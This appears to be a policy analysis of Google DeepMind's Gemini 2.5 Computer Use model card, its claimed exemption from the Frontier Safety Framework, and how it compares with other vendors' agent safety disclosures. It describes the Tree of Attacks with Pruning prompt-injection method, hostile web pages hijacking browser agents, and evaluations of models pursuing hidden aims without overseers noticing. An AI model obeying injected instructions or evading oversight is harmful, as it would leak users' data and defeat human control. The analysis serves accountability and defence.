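Under version 3.0 of the framework, Google assesses "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". It also assesses later versions of the same model that have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". To identify these versions, Google runs capability tests, which it may start whenever a round of post-training ends. It can skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate".

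These rules don't mention the tool developers use to reach a model. The framework's "Scope" section only explains that the framework concerns severe risks from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. It has no list of exclusions.

The Framework's closest phrase to the card's reasoning is "the scope of the deployment", but Google considers this later in the process, when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. The Framework's example is that a small, private deployment may pose much less risk than a large or public one. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was a public preview, so this factor wouldn't have counted much in its favor.

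The framework's approach to testing also conflicts with the card's reasoning. When Google tests a model, it tries to add "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", meaning additional software around the model, so that the results reflect what people are likely to build with it. An assessment would therefore cover the computer-use model along with whatever a capable developer might attach to it, while the card covers the model with only the tool that Google supplies.

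The framework contains no exemption of the kind the card claims, but it does leave Google room for judgement. The computer-use model is Gemini 2.5 Pro with further training, so it is most naturally read as a later version, and the remaining question is whether it gained meaningful new capabilities. Google launched it as a specialised model that outperformed its rivals at web tasks, which suggests that it did. But the framework's examples of capability tests are in areas such as coding, reasoning and languages, and computer-use training may have improved none of those. The card's results table has no column for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't see how much the extra training added even at web tasks.

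### The restriction to the tool

The card's claim that the model works only with the Computer Use tool is plausible. Google's manual documents the reverse restriction, that a developer who requests the tool with an unsupported model gets an error. But the tool doesn't limit the model to clicks and keystrokes. Developers can add their own functions, which Google says can "extend the functionality of the model". Google's example adapts the model to an Android phone with functions for opening an app, long-pressing and returning to the home screen.

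Those three functions are still "mobile user interface controls", in the card's words, but the format also allows other kinds. A developer writes a name, a description and a list of parameters, and the client code runs the function. It could run a command in a terminal or query a company's database. The model may not be especially good at using such functions, since Google gave it extra training on screens, but its base model could already call functions to read and send email in Google's injection test.

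The model also writes text, although the card lists a function call for the next action as the model's only output. In the manual's sample response, the model first writes two sentences about where the search bar is. The sample task asks for a bulleted list of the three cheapest smart fridges that meet certain requirements, with names, descriptions and prices.

Text is the main concern for chemical and biological weapons because the danger lies in knowledge and advice. A model that can write about fridges could also write about laboratory procedures, unless its training or Google's content filters prevent it. This adds little practical danger, since anyone looking for such advice could ask Gemini 2.5 Pro directly. Still, the card inaccurately describes the model as limited to interface controls.

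### What a browser can reach

Even if the model could only click and type in a browser, that would do little to limit what it could affect. A cloud administrator can delete servers from a web page, and a programmer can run commands in a terminal opened in a browser tab. An agent working in either person's logged-in browser could do the same, because the typing command accepts any text. Google evidently knew this, since its launch post lists harming a system among the actions to guard against.

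Browser access is most relevant to the cyber domain, which Google DeepMind defines as help with developing, preparing or executing an attack. Some of that preparation is ordinary web work, such as researching a company's staff, registering accounts and sending messages.

The model's limited skill is more reassuring than its type of interface. It failed nearly half of the hard tasks on Online-Mind2Web, and a high-impact attack takes far more steps than those tasks, against people who are trying to stop it. In 2025 the model probably wasn't capable of carrying one out. But this argument is about ability, which a framework assessment measures, while the card relies on the type of interface.

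### Gemini 2.5 Pro's results

Google could have made a much better argument from its earlier assessment of the base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had run its full set of tests on that model, covering versions up to 17 June 2025, and concluded that it had reached no Critical Capability Level. Those tests followed version 2.0 of the framework, which had a domain for deceptive alignment but none for harmful manipulation.

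| Domain | What Google found | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Detailed and accurate answers, but no consistent help through the hardest stages of an attack | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity, autonomous attacks | Solved 74 of 76 easy, 11 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard challenges | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity, help to human attackers | Solved 7 of 8 easy, 14 of 28 medium and 6 of 12 hard challenges | Not reached, but early-warning threshold crossed |
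| AI research | Best solutions scored 50% to 125% as well as the best expert-written ones | Not reached for full automation; "likely no" for acceleration |
| Deceptive alignment | Solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 on situational awareness | Neither of two levels reached |

In the cyber challenges, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of many attempts, a generous way to score skill that makes the assessment of danger more cautious. The stealth challenges tested whether the model could pursue a hidden aim without an overseer noticing. The situational-awareness challenges tested whether it could work out how it had been deployed and use that knowledge.

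These results carry over to the computer-use model better than the content-safety results do, because they mostly measure what a model can do rather than how readily it refuses. The computer-use model seems very unlikely to have reached the CBRN or AI-research levels when its base model hadn't.

The cyber result is more concerning because Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for giving significant help with high-impact attacks. Google sets alert thresholds well below the critical levels so that it has time to react before a model reaches one. It thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical level, and promised to test cyber capabilities more often. The computer-use model, a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out less than four months later, but the card doesn't mention whether Google included it in the additional testing.

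The older cyber tests may not settle the matter either, because the model used a command line and ran Python scripts in them. They provide little evidence of what it could do with a browser, and the new training improved its browser use. One of the four skills Google tested was reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target, and a model that navigates websites well might do better at it. The effect is probably modest, but Google could have measured it by rerunning that part of the test.

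The other gap is harmful manipulation, a domain that took effect after Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro but before the card came out.

### How Google treated Deep Think

Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025, about two months before the computer-use card. Deep Think belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro but explores several hypotheses in parallel before answering. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, had earlier quoted Google as saying it was "taking extra time" over its frontier safety evaluations. Roughly thirteen of the card's twenty pages are about the Frontier Safety Framework.

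Google ran the full tests because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already evaluated. For CBRN, the model crossed the early-warning threshold. Eight internal and seven external experts tried out attack scenarios with it, and they estimated that it gave substantial help with some stages compared with searching the web. Google couldn't yet rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it added safeguards:

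- measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers, which a red team tried to defeat;
- automated monitoring of usage, with people reviewing the cases it flagged;
- the option of disabling the accounts of people who seriously misused the model.

Google also wrote a safety case, a structured argument that these measures had reduced the risk to an appropriate level. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. In cybersecurity, Deep Think still met the early-warning threshold without reaching the critical capability level.

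Deep Think can only output text, which is more restricted than clicking buttons, but Google did not argue that this exempted it from the framework. There was good reason to examine it more closely, because it scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training for computer use is unlikely to have produced a similar jump. Google could reasonably have run every test on Deep Think and only a few on the computer-use model.

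In August, Google DeepMind decided how much testing to do based on how much the model differed from one it had already assessed. In October, its justification was instead the tool through which developers would use the model. If Google had run capability checks and found no material change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the card needed only to report that result to meet the August standard.

### Assessments of later Gemini models

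Google released Gemini 3 Pro six weeks after the computer-use card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assessed the model separately under version 3.0 of the framework and found that it reached no Critical Capability Level. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older cyber test, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. It crossed the early-warning threshold again. On manipulation, it had no significant advantage over "prior models", which suggests that Google had by then tested some earlier Gemini models in that domain too.

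The report also stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think hadn't reached the CBRN level. This helps Google's case for the computer-use model, because Deep Think is a stronger reasoner from the same family. But Google hadn't published this conclusion when it claimed the exemption.

Google ran the full CBRN tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then compared the final version with that one, found no material change in capability, and ran a limited set of additional tests as a precaution. Google explained this in a few sentences, and a similar passage in the computer-use card would have connected that card's model to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the way the framework allows.

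The argument that restricted use justified an exemption no longer worked once Google added the Computer Use tool to its general models, because developers could use those models for anything. But the timing raises a different problem. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page shows when Google last updated each card.

| Model | Latest date of its card | Computer Use tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 29 January 2026 |
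| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 29 January 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 24 June 2026 |

In each case, Google gave a model control of a browser five to ten weeks after the latest date on its card. If the cards list every revision, Google didn't revise them when it added the tool. It may have tested the models with computer use beforehand, or decided that the tool gave them no meaningful new capability. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon support the tool as of late October 2026, and their cards date from 2 September and 13 October.

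Google has continued to track the cyber threshold. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published in February 2026 and excerpted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents, reports stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro's. The model crossed the early-warning threshold but not the critical level. Google publishes full reports less often than model cards. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed only the full report for Gemini 3 Pro and referred readers to the model cards for summaries.

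### What version 3.1 changed

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April. Google left the section on scope unchanged but rewrote the rules about which model versions need an assessment.

Google now fully assesses a later version of a model only if it meets two conditions. As before, the version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google must also believe that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the framework gave this second condition as the explanation for the rule. Making it a separate condition gives Google more room to decide that a new capability doesn't require a full assessment.

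On the other hand, Google now describes the preliminary check more clearly, as an assessment of "material capability change" that it conducts on various versions of a model after post-training. Google considers the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks, and can run lighter versions of the early-warning tests if necessary. Under a new glossary definition, two versions are the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same initial training run. By that definition, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use would be a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and would get at least the preliminary check.

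Version 3.1 also contains the framework's first exemption based on how Google releases a model. Google may skip the assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The glossary limits such deployments to small, private releases for particular groups. The early-access programme for the computer-use model might have qualified, but the public preview would not have.

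Google also added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN. The other covers a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. It is defined almost identically to the lower misalignment level in version 3.0, but Google now commits to regularly assessing the remaining risk once a model reaches it. This level may become more relevant to computer-use agents as they improve, since an agent that acts for hours on someone's accounts has more chances to get around oversight than a chatbot does.

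*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the new thresholds and the clearer process for reassessing new versions. It mainly criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The new governance section doesn't identify who makes which decisions or who can block a release. The computer-use card also doesn't identify who decided that the model was out of scope. Google's index still dates that card 7 October 2025, so the exemption has apparently not been revised since the launch.

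## What other model cards report that this one leaves out

Google had published cards for several other Gemini 2.5 models before it released the computer-use model, so readers can check the new card against the company's usual practice. The table compares it with the Gemini 2.5 Pro card of 9 May 2025, the June edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) and the August card for Deep Think. "Stated" means the card contains the information, and "referred" means Google points to another document or another model's results.

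| Field | Computer Use | 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Flash | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Referred to 2.5 Pro | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Training data | Referred to 2.5 Pro; nothing on the extra training data | Stated | Stated | Stated, including the extra training |
| Hardware and software | Referred to 2.5 Pro | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| General limitations | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
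| Types of harmful content the model should not produce | One line, plus links to Google's policies | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Automated safety figures | Referred to 2.5 Pro | Stated, against 1.5 Pro | Stated, against 2.0 Flash | Stated, against 2.5 Pro |
| Results of assurance evaluations | Absent | Stated in words | Stated in words | Stated in words |
| Red-teaming findings | Absent | Absent for harmful content | Absent | Stated for weapons risks |
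| Frontier Safety Framework results | Absent; exemption claimed | Stated | Referred to 2.5 Pro | Stated |
| Harm from the model's actions in ordinary use | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Prompt injection | Stated as a risk, no figure | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rules on user confirmation | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### The extra training

Most of the "referred" fields cause readers little trouble. The computer-use model shares its architecture with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and readers can follow the link to find out which chips Google trained it on.

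The Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model card describes the model's extra training only as post-training to improve control of user interfaces. This is a gap because the base model's card can't cover that training. The Deep Think model card gives more detail in one sentence, which lists reinforcement learning (training by reward) on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, plus a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. A similar sentence about computer use could have told developers whether the model practised on live websites or on copies, and whether any of the practice pages contained hostile instructions. The second detail would have helped them judge the model's resistance to prompt injection.

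Google also disclosed in the Deep Think card that it ran its framework tests on a preliminary version, and explained how that version differed from the released one. In the computer-use card, it doesn't identify which version the red teamers tested.

### Why the Flash and Deep Think figures matter

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the closest precedent for reusing results from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind relied on Pro's framework results for Flash and explained that Flash is unlikely to have reached a Critical Capability Level because it is less capable than Pro, which had reached none. That argument is sound as long as Flash is less capable than Pro at the skills in question.

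For harmful content, though, Google ran new tests on Flash. Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash, violations rose by 8.7% for text and 12.9% for images, while instruction following improved by 33.5%. Google's reviewers attributed the increases mostly to false alarms and minor cases, as they did for Pro. Google published these unflattering results, so embarrassment isn't an obvious explanation for the missing table in the computer-use card.

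The computer-use card has this the other way round. Google borrowed the content-safety results and claimed an exemption from the framework.

Deep Think gives some idea of how much behaviour can shift within one model family. These are its results in Google's automated tests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline:

| Automated test | Deep Think compared with 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Violations, text | −16.3% |
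| Violations, several languages | −1.0% |
| Violations, image input | +2.1% |
| Tone of refusals | +16.3% |
| Instruction following while remaining safe | −9.9% |

Deep Think broke the text rules much less often than Pro, but it also refused more harmless requests, which Google counts as a loss in instruction following. Pro's figures would have been a poor guide to either result. Because of its parallel reasoning, Deep Think probably differs more from Pro than the computer-use model does, so the computer-use model's results may have shifted less. They could also have shifted towards fewer refusals, since Google was training the model to finish tasks.

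### What the card has that the others lack

The card deserves credit for the last three rows of the first table, which cover risks that the other three cards omit, such as an agent pressing the wrong button, paying the wrong person or following instructions on a stranger's web page. Google added these risks to its reporting when it released a model whose main output is an action.

These risks weren't new for Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., June 2025) describes people increasingly using Gemini to do tasks for them, with tools that give it access to their data. A developer who connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a mailbox in May 2025 could have lost private data to a hostile email, and the Pro card didn't warn of this. The computer-use card covers this subject better, even though it has no figures.

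### What developers could already measure in October 2025

It is fair to judge the card by the tests in Shi and colleagues' paper, which came out four months before the card and whose fourteen authors all worked at Google DeepMind. The email test that Google reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from this line of work.

One of the attack methods, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, would have been fairly easy to adapt. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker generates candidate instructions, tries them on the target model, discards the failures and refines the promising ones, without needing to know how the model works inside. Google could have done the same with the computer-use model by placing each candidate on a web page and sending the model a screenshot.

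SecurityWeek also reports that the method's success rate fell from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% for "Gemini 2.5". The second figure is for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the computer-use model's base, did better, so the article overstates Pro's vulnerability. It gives no figure for the computer-use model itself.

A rough test would still have been useful. If 10 of 100 hostile pages had hijacked the agent, the margin of error would have been about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough for a developer to tell whether hijackings were occasional or constant.

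Other companies were already publishing this sort of information by then. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August, includes tests of agent hijacking and of harmful tasks given to an agent. Those tests used software tools rather than a browser, so they are closer to Google's email test than to computer use. But xAI put them in the model card itself, where a developer would look first.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, is a closer rival and has its own system card. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a database of 30 prominent agents compiled by academic researchers, OpenAI trained the agent to withstand prompt injections and refuse harmful tasks, and turned its memory off at launch. Memory carries information from one conversation to the next, so turning it off presumably reduces the information a hijacked agent could leak.

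The agent also works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Google's model runs inside whatever browser the developer provides, so Google couldn't have promised the same containment. But its card could have mentioned the need for a sandbox, which Google mentions only in the manual.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's injection figures in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave the most detailed figures for a browser agent. Anthropic published it on 28 May 2026, nearly eight months after Google's card, and VentureBeat compared it with what OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by then.

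| Model or system | Setting | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Professional red teamers; 129 web environments, 10 tries in each | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | An automated attacker that adapts to the model; single attempts | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| GPT-5.5 | Connectors (links to outside services) | Attacks that OpenAI already knew | Robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better |
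| Meta's LlamaFirewall | Agent tasks using tools | AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks | 17.6% without the defence, 1.75% with it |
| Gemini 3 models | None | None published | None published |

The Claude results were measured with reasoning mode on. In the browser, turning reasoning off while keeping the safeguards brought the rate to zero across all 129 environments.

The browser figure covers about 1,290 attempts, of which roughly 400 succeeded without safeguards and about six with them. Anthropic also reports a harsher measure, the share of environments where at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 31.5% chance of success, attacks would succeed at least once in about 98% of environments. The true share must be lower if some environments are harder to attack than others, but the gap between the two measures shows that a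 user whose agent visits the same hostile page every day can infer little from one successful defence.

Saban's hand-written browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all failed on multi-step tasks, but Anthropic's professionals succeeded in 50.7% of their attempts on Sonnet 4.6 without safeguards. The professionals did better because they were more skilled and could adjust their attacks to the model's responses. If Google had reported a low attack success rate in October 2025, developers would have needed to know who wrote the attacks before they could rely on it.

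OpenAI's 0.963 isn't comparable to Anthropic's 31.5% because it covers connectors and uses attacks OpenAI had already seen. It can be compared with the 0.998 that OpenAI's own GPT-5.4-thinking scored. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from about 2 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000. Meta's figures come from another kind of test, which measures how well its guardrails protect an agent on a public benchmark.

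Anthropic's 0.5% figure applies to its own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, which include all the safeguards. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't get those safeguards. Google's safety service, by contrast, checks the computer-use model's proposed actions for every developer who uses its API. Google could therefore have measured the model with and without the service, and the result with the service would have applied to all of its customers.

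VentureBeat advises companies to treat an agent as untested in any setting for which its vendor has published no rate. That is a sensible rule for buyers, though a vendor may have run tests without publishing them, as Google probably did here.

### Computer use in Google's later cards

Google DeepMind hasn't published another card devoted to computer use. Its November 2026 index has separate cards for models that handle audio, images and robots, but computer use has been a tool inside the general models since January 2026. Any safety information Google discloses about computer use now has to go into the general cards or the manual.

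The general model cards contain very little about prompt injection. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and called the model its most secure yet, according to an earlier VentureBeat article. Google reported safety improvements relative to previous models, but no absolute attack success rates. VentureBeat later claimed in a comparison that Google had moved the subject into its separate safety framework. But the same article notes that prompt injection isn't among the domains the framework report tests, so neither the model card nor the framework report seems to give a figure for it.

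Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention computer use or prompt injection. The card came out before Google added the Computer Use tool to the model, so the omission is understandable, but Google apparently hasn't revised it since.

By May 2026, Google was measuring computer use in a general model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 78.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified, compared with 65.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its safety section gives violation rates for text and images but doesn't cover hijacked agents or mistaken purchases. The card recommends the model for "multi-week enterprise processes", where even a low error rate would produce some mistakes.

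The scores also vary with the source. Google's card lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%, but The Decoder's article on the June launch of computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash lists it at 78.4%, level with Google's model. One of the two figures may be out of date. The Next Web complained at the time that Google hadn't compared the built-in tool with the old standalone model. Google couldn't have compared them on OSWorld, because the 2025 model didn't support desktop control, but it could have used a web or Android benchmark.

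The 3.5 Flash card improves on the October 2025 card in two ways. It reports a result from human red teaming, though only in one sentence. The testers looked beyond Google's strict content policies, compared the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found "no egregious concerns". The card also explains that Google didn't repeat the full framework assessment because Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached no critical level. Google did run extra cyber tests, because earlier models in the series had crossed the alert threshold.

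Google's June 2026 launch post covered prompt injection but gave no success rates, and Google apparently didn't add the subject to the card.

The next two cards mostly refer readers to earlier ones. The limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, from July 2026, mentions work on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its rules. It doesn't mention web pages that hijack the model, and it refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for more detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August 2026, has the same wording but refers readers to the 3.6 card.

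For limitations, the Gemini 3.7 Flash card links to the 3.6 Flash card, and the links continue through the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published that last card before it let Gemini 3 Pro operate a browser. Referring to an earlier card avoids repetition when a new model is much like the last one, but it works badly when the feature that causes the risk was added partway along the chain.

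### The AI Agent Index's credit

The computer-use card received its most favourable outside notice in February 2026, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index covers 30 agents, with 45 fields for each filled in from public information available by the end of 2025. It reports that 135 of the 240 safety-related fields had no public information and that only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations.

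AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies four agents, out of 13 with the highest levels of autonomy, whose developers published something specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Compared with the other nine, Google did well to publish anything of this kind.

The sources describe the credit differently. The University of Cambridge's press release for the study, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, credits the four with "agent-specific system cards", which accurately describes the computer-use card. The paper and the website refer to safety evaluations, which is too generous because the card has no safety results.

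The Index's own data supports this narrower reading. AI Agent Index's *Gemini*, the entry for Google's chat app, takes two safeguards from the computer-use card: training the model to recognise high-stakes actions, and the monitoring system that runs while it works. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's documents for the risks that Google evaluated and the results. It also places the app at the two lowest of the Index's five autonomy levels because the app keeps returning to the user for instructions, which is hard to reconcile with a list of highly autonomous agents. The list is evidently about the separate model for developers, whose card supplied only a small part of this entry.

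The Index's eight safety fields make a reasonable checklist for the card by itself:

| Safety field in the Index | In the computer-use card |
|---|---|
| Guardrails | Yes |
| Sandboxing | No |
| Types of risk evaluated | Names the risks, doesn't report on evaluating them |
| Safety evaluation results | No |
| Third-party testing | Browserbase's tests of skill only |
| Benchmarks | Yes |
| Bug bounty (payments for reported flaws) | No |
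| Known incidents | No |

If the two partial answers count as half each, the card fills three of the eight fields and leaves about 63% blank, close to the Index's average of 64% for browser agents. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because the Index's figure is based on all of a company's public documents and the card is only one. For example, Google runs a bug bounty, and its manual covers sandboxing.

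Staufer's main criticism of the industry partly applies to this card. In the press release, he objects that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". He argues that an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also affect its safety, and that few developers share tests of those. Google did write a document about the agent, but it relied on the underlying model for the safety results.

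The Index also has fields for how agents identify themselves to websites, which Google's card doesn't mention. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where a visit came from. At least six agents imitate human browsing to get past anti-bot systems. Google couldn't sign requests from a browser that the developer runs, but it could have asked developers to identify their agents to websites.

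Staufer and colleagues studied documents and ran no tests, so the credit they give is not evidence that Google's safeguards work. hCaptcha did test the model and found no lasting refusals.
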